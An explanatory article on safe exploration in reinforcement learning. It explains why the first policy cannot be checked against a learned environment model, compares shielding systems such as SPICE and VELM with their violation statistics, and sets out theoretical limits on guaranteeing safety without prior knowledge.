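# Making the first policy safe before any verified model of the environment exists

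## Why can the first policy not be checked against a model?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a task by trial and error. It acts, observes the result, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. On a physical machine, even a very early error can injure someone or wreck the machine. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that random exploration easily breaks a robot before any learning has taken place.

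Safe exploration means learning by acting in the real environment without breaking a safety rule along the way. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) require every intermediate policy to be safe, as well as the final one. One approach is to learn a model of the environment from data and check each new policy against the model before running it. But the first policy has to run before the model exists, because it gathers the first data for the model. In *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022) acknowledge this gap in their own system, SPICE, and suggest two ways to narrow it.

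### A cart with unknown brakes

A cart rolls along a straight track towards a ledge. It must carry its load to a mark near the edge as fast as it can and stop before the ledge, but nobody has measured its brakes.

The state of the cart is whatever one needs to know about its present situation to work out what can happen next. Here two numbers will do: the distance d to the ledge in metres and the speed v in metres per second. Ten times a second a computer picks an action: drive, coast or brake. A policy, which control engineers call a controller, is the rule that picks the action from the state. "Drive at 2 m/s, and brake as soon as d falls below 2.5" is a policy. The rules by which the state changes are the dynamics. If the brakes take b metres per second off the speed every second, then a tenth of a second of braking moves the cart from (d, v) to

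d′ = d − 0.1v + 0.005b,  v′ = v − 0.1b,

and a cart that starts braking at speed v comes to rest after v²/(2b) metres. All of this is school physics except the value of b.

Researchers usually write such a problem down as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, a reward for each step, a starting state, and, for every state and action, a probability for each possible next state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend on the present state and action alone, however the cart came to be there. (If the brakes weaken as they heat up, the brake temperature has to go into the state, or the assumption fails.)

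An environment model describes which states can follow from each state and action. It may be the two equations above with a number filled in for b, or a neural network trained on recordings. The tutorial by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, covers the general case, in which the next state is a function of the current state, the action and a random disturbance, and engineers may know only part of that function or none of it.

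A safety property marks some states as forbidden, here every state with d ≤ 0, and entering one is a safety violation. Avoiding forbidden states one step at a time is not enough. At 2 m/s and half a metre from the edge, the cart is still on the track, but it can stop in time only if it brakes harder than 4 m/s². *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) calls a state viable if, starting there, some policy can avoid failure with high probability over a fixed number of future steps, the horizon. A useful safety check therefore has to predict future states, which requires a model.

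Verification is a proof that a policy keeps the safety property in a given environment model. Suppose the model has b = 1, so the cart needs 2 metres to stop from 2 m/s. Because the computer acts only every tenth of a second, the policy above may start braking up to 0.2 metres late, at 2.3 metres, and the cart still stops with 0.3 metres to spare. This argument covers every start farther out than 2.5 metres at 2 m/s or less, which is more than any set of test runs could cover, but it applies only to the model with b = 1. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) states generally that provable guarantees relate to the model and not to the actual system. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) applies the phrase "garbage-in, garbage-out" to model checking, the automated form of such proofs.

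A shield checks each action while the policy runs and replaces any that it cannot show to be safe. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe how to build one in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. A program takes an environment model and a safety property and computes a risk for every state and action, which is the probability of a violation within the horizon if the cart takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can. When the policy picks an action whose risk exceeds a set threshold, the shield substitutes a different one. Pranger and Könighofer mention braking as a simple substitute, but whether braking is safe for the cart depends on b.

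### The learning loop

Systems that check policies against a learned model go round a loop:

1. Run the current policy on the real cart.
2. Record each transition, meaning the state, the action, the reward and the next state. One entry might read: 3.0 metres and 2.0 m/s, brake, 2.805 metres and 1.9 m/s.
3. Fit an environment model to the records. The entry above gives b = 1.
4. Improve the policy inside the model.
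5. Verify the improved policy against the model, or build a shield from the model.
6. Go back to step 1 with the new policy.

In step 4, the model is useful even to people with no interest in safety. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the idea as drawing on both real transitions from the environment and synthetic ones from the learned model. A computer can generate a million synthetic approaches to the ledge overnight without a real cart falling off.

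The safety check in step 5 needs the model from step 3, which is built from step 2's records. Those records come from a run, and the first run needs a policy, π0. When π0 starts, the data set is empty, so step 3 has not produced a model and step 5 has nothing to check π0 against. The loop cannot protect the cart until the second pass, when its accuracy depends on the first records.

Checking the first policy against an untrained model would not show that the policy is safe on the cart. A neural network's random initial parameters define an environment model of sorts before any data arrive, and a proof about that model would be valid, but the parameters have no connection to the cart.

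Bayesian methods offer a better objection to the claim that π0 cannot be checked against a model. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error bar to every prediction, can make predictions before anyone has recorded a single transition, and π0 could be checked against those. Schoellig and colleagues list what the method needs beforehand: a prior mean function, a covariance kernel (which fixes, among other things, how smoothly the dynamics vary) and a noise model. Somebody has to choose these. If the choice reflects real knowledge of the cart, π0 can be checked against a model, but that knowledge came from outside the loop.

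Relying on prior data can leave the same question open. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) write in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that shields typically assume the safety-relevant dynamics are known, a requirement "seldom met in practice". Their method starts instead from existing data, taken from previous executions or a simulator. Eisele and colleagues also list initial environment data among the inputs to their algorithm. These are reasonable starting points, but if the data came from the real system, some policy was already running when they were recorded, and we still need to explain what made that policy safe.

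### Three causes of harm

Suppose the cart goes over the ledge. There are three quite different explanations, and they call for different repairs.

The policy may have been unsafe even in the model. Suppose the model has b = 1, so the cart needs 2 metres to stop from 2 m/s, and the improved policy saves time by braking with only 1.8 metres left. The cart then falls even in the model. A learning method can produce such a policy if it only subtracts a penalty for falls from the reward and the penalty is too small, or if it estimates safety inaccurately from samples. Anderson and colleagues observe that many methods with statistical safety bounds allow this kind of error. A sound proof or a sound shield rules it out within the horizon that the check covers.

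The model may also have been wrong, in which case the policy can fail even though the proof contains no mistake. The policy that brakes at 2.5 metres is provably safe for b = 1. But if the floor is damp and the real brakes achieve only b = 0.8, the cart needs 2.5 metres to stop and goes over the edge.

Wrong models are more dangerous than this example suggests, because step 4 of the loop searches for policies that do well in the model, and a policy can do well by relying on the model's errors. Suppose every recorded run stayed below 2 m/s. Eisele and colleagues note that a learned model is typically unreliable outside its training data, which for this cart means at 2 m/s and above. The reward favours speed, so the search favours policies that drive the cart at those speeds.

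*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this failure precisely. Two environment models are exploitable if some policy π earns more than another policy π′ under one model but less under the other. When one of the models is the real environment, optimising in the other can lead to a policy that earns less in reality than an alternative. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable once the set of candidate policies is large. The theorem is about reward, so a reversal does not necessarily mean a fall, but good results in an imperfect model are still weaker evidence than they look.

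Finally, there may have been no model at all, as with π0. This differs from having a wrong model because the usual repairs are unavailable. Engineers can test a fitted model on records they held back, widen its error bars, or collect more data. Before the first run, they have no records to hold back and no measured error to widen, and collecting data is the step they are trying to make safe. At 3 metres and 2 m/s, the cart stops in time only if b is greater than 2/3, and without data the engineers cannot check whether it is.

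Model-free reinforcement learning improves a policy directly from experience without fitting a model of the environment, and it needs no knowledge of the dynamics. The overview of method families by Schoellig and colleagues lists its guarantees as "none intrinsic".

### Why a simulator does not settle the matter

Trying π0 in a simulator first is often the right thing to do. Yang and colleagues say that where a high-fidelity simulator exists, the program can learn there and safe exploration becomes unnecessary. But they add that perfect simulators are rarely available for robots and self-driving cars.

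A simulator is an environment model that people wrote before the run. It gives the verifier something to check π0 against, which moves π0 from the no-model case to the case where the model may be wrong. For the cart, someone has to enter a value for b. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes how such inputs can be wrong. Friction, mass and inertia are hard to measure and can change over time, battery voltage drops under load, and parts wear. The paper lists overshooting or undershooting by the policy as one symptom of wrong parameters, and for the cart an overshoot is the accident.

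A model's errors can be large and uneven. The robot-arm benchmark *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compared the same policies in simulation and on real hardware, and every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Among paired trials with different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the real robot. One policy put a single object into a bin in nine out of nine simulated trials but only three out of nine real ones. Much of the trouble on the bin tasks arose because the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the arm displaced it more easily. These were task failures, not safety violations, and the simulator was still useful for telling better policies from worse ones. But a first policy must be safe in absolute terms, and even the best of five candidates may be unsafe.

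The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that fails to open a real drawer. Engineers use its logs and a scan to recreate the situation in a simulator, where the drawer opens easily. The simulator lacked whatever caused the failure, and the engineers could learn this only because a real robot had already failed.

The same survey points out that policies "trained in simulation" often depend a good deal on real data, which engineers use to set the simulator's parameters or reconstruct scenes. If the simulated cart has the right b, someone probably measured it by braking the real cart, or one very like it, and would also have needed a safe way to do that.

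### The problem as stated, and the remedies

Anderson and colleagues define the goal as a sequence of policies π0, π1, …, πN. The last should earn the most reward, and every policy after π0 should reach an unsafe state with probability below a chosen bound δ. They exempt π0 because they assume nothing is known about the environment in advance. In their list of limitations, they say that SPICE can offer no safety guarantee for the policy that gathers the data for the first model, since at that time "there is no model to verify against".

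One of the two remedies they suggest is to assume a conservative initial model and refine it over time. A conservative model includes the worst behaviour that the real environment may show. The idea is old in verification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) explains that the environment model is typically "over-approximate" and may include more behaviours than are possible. For the cart, one might assume that b could be as low as 0.25. The cart would then need 8 metres to stop from 2 m/s, so π0 has to brake very early or move very slowly. If the real brakes are at least that good, a proof in the conservative model also holds for the real cart, and each recorded stop can justify a higher value of b.

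The other suggestion is to combine partial expert knowledge with learned dynamics. An engineer can write down the equations of motion, called the nominal model, without any data. A learned correction, called the residual, then covers only what the equations miss, such as how the brakes fade with heat. On the first run the correction has not been learned yet, so the safety of π0 depends on how wrong the engineer's equations might be.

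A third remedy is to begin with a policy that people already trust, such as that of an operator who has driven this cart for years or a cautious hand-written controller that has never let it near the edge. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* that hand-designed controllers and human demonstrations are the classical source of the first data. The trusted policy can also stay on as a backup that takes over whenever the learning policy may be unsafe, as in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026). Whether this removes the need for a model is open to dispute. Anderson and colleagues counted methods that start from a user-supplied safe policy among the techniques that require a predefined model of the dynamics.

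## What do systems that verify against a learned model do about their first policy?

SPICE and a later system, VELM, both learn the environment model from scratch and run a formal safety check inside the learning loop. Wang and Zhu presented VELM in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* (2024). Both systems run their first policy, π0, without protection, and both papers exempt it from their definition of safe exploration.

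Wang and Zhu bound unsafe behaviour separately at each time step of a run. Like Anderson and colleagues, they start the bound at π1, because π0 "can exhibit arbitrary (unsafe) behavior" when the dynamics are unknown. Under either definition, a system that drives the cart over the ledge on its first run but never again counts as having explored safely. Both teams ran their experiments in simulators, where such a fall does no harm, but with a single real cart it would end the learning.

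### SPICE step by step

SPICE starts its learning loop with a random policy, π0. This policy acts in the real environment without a shield during the first epoch (the first pass through the loop), and the shield operates from the second epoch on. In the experiments, each model update followed ten real episodes, or attempts at the task, so π0 made about ten attempts without protection.

The shield uses the weakest precondition, a concept the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra developed for checking programs. A weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a required output. If a program adds 1 to x and the result must be greater than 0, the weakest precondition is x > −1. SPICE treats the environment model as the program. It replaces the model near the current state with a linear equation plus a bounded error, then works backwards from the requirement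 that all the next states are safe to a condition on the actions available now.

Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with a car that must obey a speed limit of 1. Its speed changes at each step by

v′ = v + 0.1a + ε,

where a is the acceleration the policy chooses and ε is noise between −0.01 and 0.01. The car is now travelling at 0.9, the policy proposes an acceleration of 1, and the shield looks two steps ahead. Call the two accelerations a0 and a1. The speeds after one and two steps are

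v1 = 0.9 + 0.1a0 + ε1,

v2 = 0.9 + 0.1a0 + 0.1a1 + ε1 + ε2.

Both must stay at or below 1 whatever the noise does, so the shield sets each ε to its worst value, 0.01. The conditions become

0.91 + 0.1a0 ≤ 1, or a0 ≤ 0.9,

0.92 + 0.1a0 + 0.1a1 ≤ 1, or a0 + a1 ≤ 0.8.

The proposed acceleration of 1 breaks the first condition, so the shield picks the pair that satisfies both conditions and whose a0 is closest to the proposal. Anderson and colleagues give the answer as 0.8, which is right only if neither acceleration can be negative. A car that can brake may take a0 = 0.9 now and a1 = −0.1 next and still obey the limit, but one that can only coast has to leave room now for the second step's noise. The safest choice now therefore depends on what the car can do at the next step, as it did for the cart and its brakes.

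The car executes only a0. At the next step, the shield measures the new speed and recalculates, so a1 is used only to show that a safe continuation exists.

### Why SPICE looks only five steps ahead

A longer horizon reveals dangers earlier, which should improve safety. But to predict many steps ahead, a model has to use its own predictions as inputs, so errors accumulate.

Suppose the model's prediction for a single step is off by at most ε. Let L be the largest factor by which the real dynamics can stretch the gap between two nearby states in one step (mathematicians call it a Lipschitz constant). If the prediction is already off by e, one more step turns that gap into at most L × e and adds a new error of at most ε. After K steps the total is at most

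ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1)).

*Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) uses this bound and notes that L is normally above 1 for chaotic systems and for robots handling objects. The bound then grows exponentially with the number of steps. With L = 1.1, it is about 6 times the one-step error after five steps and about 1,160 times after fifty. With L = 1, it is 50 times the one-step error after fifty steps, and with L = 0.9 it never exceeds 10 times that error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also states that long predictions amplify small errors quickly unless the dynamics pull nearby states together.

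This is a worst-case bound, and measured errors often grow more slowly. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four learned models over increasing horizons. MoSim's error was fairly low over short horizons but then grew exponentially, while the errors of the other three changed much less with the horizon. Still, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) counts compounding error as a central and long-recognised weakness of learned models, even those that are accurate at each step.

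In SPICE, the accumulated error can leave the shield with no action to choose. If the car in the speed-limit example cannot brake, each step adds up to 0.01 of noise, so with a ten-step horizon the only permitted plan is to coast throughout. With eleven steps, the worst-case speed is 0.9 + 0.11 = 1.01 even if the car coasts, so no plan passes the check, although the car is in no immediate danger.

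In Anderson and colleagues' experiments, SPICE with a one-step horizon easily drifted into states from which no safe action remained. Very long horizons also increased violations on several tasks, because the conditions became impossible to satisfy and SPICE fell back on a simple backup controller that could not always keep the system safe. They chose a horizon of five steps for every task.

### How often SPICE broke the rules

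Anderson and colleagues counted safety violations during training on ten simulated tasks and compared SPICE with two other methods. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) learns without a model and limits violations only on average. CSC-MBPO uses the same learning loop as SPICE, but its shield is a neural network trained to estimate the long-term danger of an action. The team wrote CSC-MBPO because the code for the original neural shield was unavailable. The rows below are ordered from SPICE's best result against CSC-MBPO to its worst, with the two tasks that had no violations last.

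| Task | SPICE | CSC-MBPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| mountain-car | 6 | 2,389 | 2,374 |
| obstacle | 2 | 124 | 708 |
| pendulum | 1,211 | 2,610 | 1,933 |
| road-2d | 41 | 64 | 103 |
| noisy-road-2d | 31 | 37 | 286 |
| obstacle2 | 1,861 | 1,773 | 5,592 |
| car-racing | 1,169 | 1,047 | 2,047 |
| acc (adaptive cruise control) | 286 | 137 | 684 |
| road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| noisy-road | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SPICE never did worse than CPO, but it did worse than CSC-MBPO on acc, car-racing and obstacle2. Anderson and colleagues suggest this is because the linear equation may fit the environment poorly, and because a five-step check can miss a danger that a neural network trained on long-term outcomes would catch.

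On average, SPICE had 73% fewer violations than CSC-MBPO and 89% fewer than CPO. These figures come from a geometric mean of the ratios on each task, and two tasks dominate it. CSC-MBPO had about 400 times as many violations as SPICE on mountain-car and 62 times as many on obstacle. Without these two tasks, the same calculation gives CSC-MBPO only about 9% more violations than SPICE. SPICE had a moderate advantage on a few of the remaining tasks and none on the rest.

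The totals cover the whole of training, so they give only an upper bound on the violations π0 caused. On obstacle, π0 caused at most the 2 violations in SPICE's total, probably because the obstacle there stands to one side of the route and a randomly acting robot seldom reaches it. How dangerous an unshielded first policy is depends a great deal on what surrounds the starting point. On pendulum and obstacle2, with more than a thousand violations each, π0 may have been far more harmful, but those totals also include failures of the shield in later epochs.

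Such counts also vary with the set-up. In 2026, Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, including SPICE's first author, Greg Anderson, reran SPICE as a comparison for a new system, SPARKD. Their paper, *Safer Policies via Affine Representations using Koopman Dynamics*, reports 74 violations for SPICE on acc, 494 on pendulum and none on car-racing, where the original paper reported 1,169. The new runs had a different length, ended an episode at the first violation and added a penalty for it, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable.

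### How VELM checks a whole task

VELM follows the same loop, with an unshielded random π0 in the first epoch. Wang and Zhu changed both the model and the controller that the verifier analyses so that the check could cover the entire task instead of the next five steps.

VELM's model is a formula, which it finds by symbolic regression, a search for an expression that predicts the recorded next states. The expressions are built from variables, constants, the four arithmetic operations, sines and cosines. In CartPole, a test in which a cart has to balance a pole, one of the equations the search found was that the cart's position increases at each step by 0.02 times its speed. For the cart with unknown brakes, a successful search would return the equations of motion from school physics with a number in place of b.

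No formula fits noisy records exactly, so VELM adds an error band. The band extends in each direction by the formula's largest error on the data collected so far, on the assumption that no future error will be larger. If the formula predicts that the cart loses 0.100 m/s in each tenth of a second of braking, and the recorded losses range from 0.098 to 0.102 m/s, the band is ±0.002 m/s. VELM trains the policy with errors drawn at random from the band, then verifies it against all errors in the band at once.

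The neural network that VELM trains as its policy is hard to verify over a long run. VELM therefore trains a simpler controller to imitate it, whose action at time t is a linear function of the state:

action = gain(t) × state + offset(t).

The gain and offset may differ at every time step, which lets the simple controller follow the network fairly closely. The controller must also pass verification. When it fails, the verifier calculates how far the worst predicted state breaks the safety rule, and training penalises this violation more and more heavily until it reaches zero.

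VELM starts from the set of all permitted starting states and computes a reachable set, which contains every state the simple controller could reach one step later, for any error in the band. It computes the next reachable set from that one, and so on to the end of the task. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, the simple controller is safe in the model for the whole task.

The shield then lets the neural network act freely inside the verified sets. When the network proposes an action, the shield computes the range of possible next states. If that range lies within one of the reachable sets up to the next time step, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the simple controller acts, and its action is certain to lead from one verified set into the next as long as the real environment stays within the error band. In Wang and Zhu's cruise-control example, the shield sometimes has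 to intervene well before a crash, because in the last few steps even the hardest braking couldn't prevent it.

Wang and Zhu chose formulas partly because errors in set calculations grow quickly when the model is a neural network. The simple controller also limits how errors accumulate because it reacts to what has happened, whereas SPICE looks for one fixed sequence of actions that works for all possible noise. Suppose the car in the speed-limit example can brake and always chooses a = −5 × (v − 0.9). Each step then halves any deviation from 0.9 before new noise is added, so the speed never rises above 0.92 for any number of steps.

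### What VELM's experiments found

Wang and Zhu tested VELM on ten simulated tasks, six of them from the SPICE experiments. Across all ten, VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE. They report nearly zero violations during training "except for the initial controller π0".

That exception matters more for the first-policy problem than the percentage does. If the later policies almost never break the rules, most of the remaining violations must come from π0, the policy that the definition leaves out. A better model and a stronger proof have prevented nearly all the other violations in these tasks, but neither can prevent the ones π0 causes.

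VELM's shield also interfered less than SPICE's, replacing about 17% of the policy's actions on average over the ten tasks, compared with about 54%. On CartPole the figures were 12% and 81%. Wang and Zhu attribute the difference to SPICE's linear equations, whose errors can make the shield intervene needlessly or miss real dangers. On Pendulum, SPICE's intervention rate was zero. VELM intervened most on LALO20, a model of a molecular network that starts close to the forbidden states. It replaced 49% of actions there, and LALO20 was the only task on which VELM earned clearly less reward than an unshielded learner.

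VELM could not be compared with CRABS, which learns a neural network as its safety certificate, because CRABS completed only about ten episodes a day. VELM also has trouble scaling to robots with many joints. *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding* (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the SPARKD team that year, introduces a system called RAMPS for these robots. When the team tried VELM on them, training was unstable, with more than 1,000 violations in the first 20,000 to 30,000 steps.

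### How accurate does the model have to be?

SPICE and VELM come with nearly the same theorem. Let δM be the probability that the real next state falls outside the model's error band, for any state and action. If the system starts in a safe state and the shield can always find an action, the system is still safe after t steps with probability at least

(1 − δM)^t.

The verification guarantees safety as long as every step stays within the band. Each step does so with probability at least 1 − δM, so t steps in a row do so with probability at least (1 − δM)^t. This risk accumulates separately from the growing prediction errors above, because each additional step could fall outside the band even if the reachable sets stay small.

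To be safe with probability at least 1 − δ over a task of H steps, the model must satisfy (1 − δM)^H ≥ 1 − δ. Solving for δM gives

δM ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/H).

For a 99% chance of completing 200 steps safely, δ is 0.01 and H is 200, so δM can be at most about 0.00005, or one miss by the model in 20,000 steps. With SPICE's five-step horizon, the model can miss on one step in 500, but the guarantee covers only those five steps.

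Both papers print a different formula. Anderson and colleagues give δM < 1 − (1 − δ)/exp(H − 1), and Wang and Zhu give the same expression with exp(H). The theorem is sound, but neither formula follows from it. Both get looser as the task gets longer, when they should get tighter. With δ = 0.01 and H = 5, the SPICE version would accept a model that misses on 98% of steps. For such a model, the probability of safety guaranteed by the theorem after five steps is about three in a billion.

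A miss rate of one in 20,000 is hard to verify with data from a first run. To show with 95% confidence that a model meets it, engineers would need about 60,000 independent test transitions with no misses. Ten episodes of 200 steps supply only 2,000. Even if the model got all of them right, engineers could conclude with the same confidence only that it misses less than about once in 670 transitions, which supports a guarantee of roughly 74% over 200 steps. The test transitions must also be separate from the data used to set the band, because a band drawn around the largest prediction error in a data set contains that whole data set by construction.

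### An error band from the first policy's data

The theorem requires δM to hold for every state and action, but VELM estimates the band from the states its policies have visited. More data from those states would not fix this deeper weakness. In the second epoch, when the shield first operates, all of the data comes from π0.

Suppose that π0 stays near the starting point and never exceeds 1 m/s. At these speeds the brakes slow the cart by 1 m/s every second, with little variation, and VELM fits a formula with a band of 2%. Above 1 m/s the real brakes slow it by only 0.6 m/s every second, but there is no sign of this in the records. According to the model, the cart needs at most 2.04 metres to stop from 2 m/s, so a policy that starts braking between 2.3 and 2.5 metres from the ledge passes verification. The real cart needs 3 metres, so it goes over the ledge.

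VELM refits the model whenever a new transition falls outside the band. Here the first tenth of a second of braking would contradict the model, since the cart would lose 0.06 m/s instead of at least 0.098. But by then the cart is travelling at 2 m/s with less than 3 metres left, and no action can save it, so refitting helps only from the next run on.

Wang and Zhu argue that formulas extrapolate well. Physical systems often obey compact equations, and if a search finds the right equation from slow runs, that equation also holds for fast ones. This is a good reason to prefer a formula to a neural network, and the near-zero violations after π0 suggest that the approach worked on their tasks. But those tasks are simulated with compact equations, which favours the method. Worn brakes and damp floors may not follow one equation at all speeds.

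RAMPS measures its error on held-out records, so it doesn't test a band on the data that produced it. Its theorem assumes that the test errors are independent draws from one distribution, and the guarantee over K steps has the form 1 − Kδ, where δ here is the chance of leaving the band at one step. Ambadkar and colleagues' experiments favour a band that covers 99% of the held-out errors. With that band, δ is above 0.01 however many records there are, so the guarantee falls to zero within 100 steps. Held-out records from slow runs also provide no information about fast ones. The margin for error was still essential in practice. When Ambadkar and colleagues removed it from the shield, violations continued throughout training.

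*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a shield that uses a different kind of model, which attaches error bars to its predictions, and a backup controller prepared in advance. This shield also allowed violations early in training, because the error bars were not yet reliable. By the end of training it prevented them all, although the policy was still unsafe without it.

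### The exemption in 2026

Newer systems have kept the definition. RAMPS requires safety only from π1 onwards, giving the lack of a prior model as the reason and citing SPICE and VELM as precedents. But its introduction lists VELM among methods with formal guarantees "from the first interaction", which Wang and Zhu's own definition rules out.

SPARKD exempts π0 too. Its algorithm collects an initial data set before the loop begins but doesn't specify a safe way to do it. SPARKD does ease one of SPICE's difficulties. When no plan is safe for all five steps, its shield can accept predicted violations at later steps, at a heavy penalty, as long as the immediate action is safe. The guarantee then covers only the next step, so a cart moving at 2 m/s half a metre from the edge could be safe for that step and still go over afterwards.

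Ambadkar and colleagues are more explicit than their predecessors about what would end the exemption. They write in the SPARKD paper that the definition could include π0 if the system started with an approximate model of the dynamics, a set of recorded runs or a safe policy.

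## Can anything be guaranteed with no prior knowledge at all?

SPICE, VELM and their successors exempt the first policy from their definitions of safety. A better algorithm could not have removed this exemption without more information.

### One fatal action among k

A machine has k unlabelled buttons. One destroys the machine and the others do no harm, but nothing indicates which is which. A program has to press one. There are k possible worlds, one for each button that might be the destructive one.

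Before the first press, the program has the same information in every world, so it follows the same rule in all of them. However elaborate the computation behind it, the rule comes down to k probabilities that add up to 1. Call them p1 to pk, where pi is the chance of pressing button i. In the world where button i is fatal, the program destroys the machine with probability pi. The largest of k numbers is at least as big as their average, so

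max(p1, …, pk) ≥ (p1 + … + pk)/k = 1/k.

Every rule therefore has at least a 1/k chance of destroying the machine in some possible world. Choosing uniformly at random makes that chance exactly 1/k in every world, so no rule has a better worst case. Always starting with the same button is safe in k − 1 worlds and destroys the machine in the other.

With ten buttons the risk is 10%, and 99% safety requires at least a hundred. Extra buttons help only because we have assumed that just one is fatal, which is itself prior knowledge. If any m of the k buttons might be fatal, each button is fatal in a fraction m/k of the possible worlds, and the bound rises to m/k. If all of them might be fatal, no rule can guarantee any safety.

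If the program survives its first press, it can safely keep pressing the same button, provided that harmless buttons stay harmless, but it learns nothing about the others. Trying j different buttons in random order carries a risk of j/k.

A prior belief helps only if it is right. A program given the prior belief that button 3 is probably harmless will press it even if it is fatal.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the two-action version the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If the program tries an untried action, it could be stuck with low reward, but if it never tries that action, it could miss the high reward.

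### A harmless action that teaches nothing

If the machine also has a "wait" button that the engineers know is harmless, a program that always waits will never destroy the machine in any world. But if waiting looks the same in all k worlds, it gives the program no information about which world it is in, however many times it waits.

Let q be the probability that the program ever presses one of the other buttons. Until it does, its records are identical in every world, so each button's chance of being the first one pressed is also the same in every world. These chances add up to q, so at least one of them is q/k or more. Zero risk in every world therefore requires q = 0, which means the program waits for ever.

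For example, an engineer could watch a parked cart for a year without learning the strength of its brakes, b. Rolling the cart slowly and braking far from the ledge would reveal b, but the engineer needs to know something about the dynamics already to know that this test is harmless.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study this choice over T rounds. In each round the program receives an input and either abstains, which earns 0 and reveals nothing, or commits to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but may lose any amount. They measure regret, the reward the program misses compared with the best choices. Learning succeeds if regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

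Even if committing pays off on one familiar input and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, a program that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. The proof uses a reward of 1 − L × distance from the familiar input, and inputs so widely scattered that their average distance from it is infinite. The expected loss from the first commitment is then infinite too. Standard algorithms that begin by trying every option once take this risk.

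Even a cautious program can have high regret. Suppose every input lies at distance T from the familiar input. In one possible world committing always earns 1, and in another it earns 1 − LT. If the program ever commits, it loses at least LT − 1 in the bad world, and if it never does, it misses a total reward of T in the good one. Since it cannot tell the worlds apart before committing, its average regret over the two grows in proportion to T whatever it does. Liaw and Plaut show that learning is possible when the inputs come from one fixed distribution. Their algorithm commits only near the familiar input, where L limits the loss, so it still makes mistakes, but none larger than the designer has accepted.

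### Traps and the way home

Much of the theory of exploration assumes that no harm is permanent. This assumption, called ergodicity, means that from any state some policy leads to any other state. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) paraphrase it as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually" and point out that it fails for most physical systems. For example, a helicopter that has crashed cannot return to the states it was in before.

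An alternative is to require that the machine be able to return to its starting state. Engineers choose a safety level, say 0.98. If someone recalls the machine at a random moment, a return policy must bring it back with at least that probability. The probability is an average over a prior belief, which assigns a weight to every environment the engineers consider possible.

A single return policy has to work in all of these environments. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, two maps are equally likely, and after a certain move the way home runs through a different place on each. A way home certainly exists, but the machine lacks the information to choose the right route, as in the button problem with k = 2.

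Even given a belief about the environment, deciding whether any policy meets the safety level is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a maze whose passages open or close according to the values of yes-or-no variables. The belief gives every combination of values the same weight, so a way home is possible exactly when some combination solves the puzzle. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore compute a lower bound on the chance of return by planning in the average of the possible environments and subtracting a penalty wherever the belief is uncertain. Any policy whose bound meets the safety level is safe under the belief, though this test may reject good policies. In one small grid world, the method overestimated the probability of failure by a factor of two.

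They tested the method on a simulated rover crossing 2 square kilometres of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could get trapped in craters. With ordinary exploration, the rover soon got stuck in one and reduced the uncertainty of the height map by only 3,214 units of entropy. The reduction was 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98 and 35,975 at 0.70, but at 1.0 the rover could not explore at all. Safety helped learning here because a stuck rover gathers no new information. Planning with the average environment but without the penalty did as badly as ordinary exploration.

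This rover started with a prior belief based on existing height maps with one measurement per metre, and it could measure slopes from a distance before driving onto them. Moldovan and Abbeel consider it critical for safety that a machine can learn about an action before trying it, which is impossible with the k buttons.

### Learners that have to try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a harsher result for programs that never stop exploring. The program runs forever without resets and cannot rule out any environment that a computer could simulate. It is asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable from its current situation. A program that has fallen into a trap can meet this standard, since no policy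 would do better from inside the trap.

The theorem also assumes No Heaven, meaning that the real environment never offers nearly maximal reward forever. Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the program's destruction, either something destroys the program or it becomes unable to bring about its own destruction. For a capable machine in the real world, that inability would mean a severe loss of its powers.

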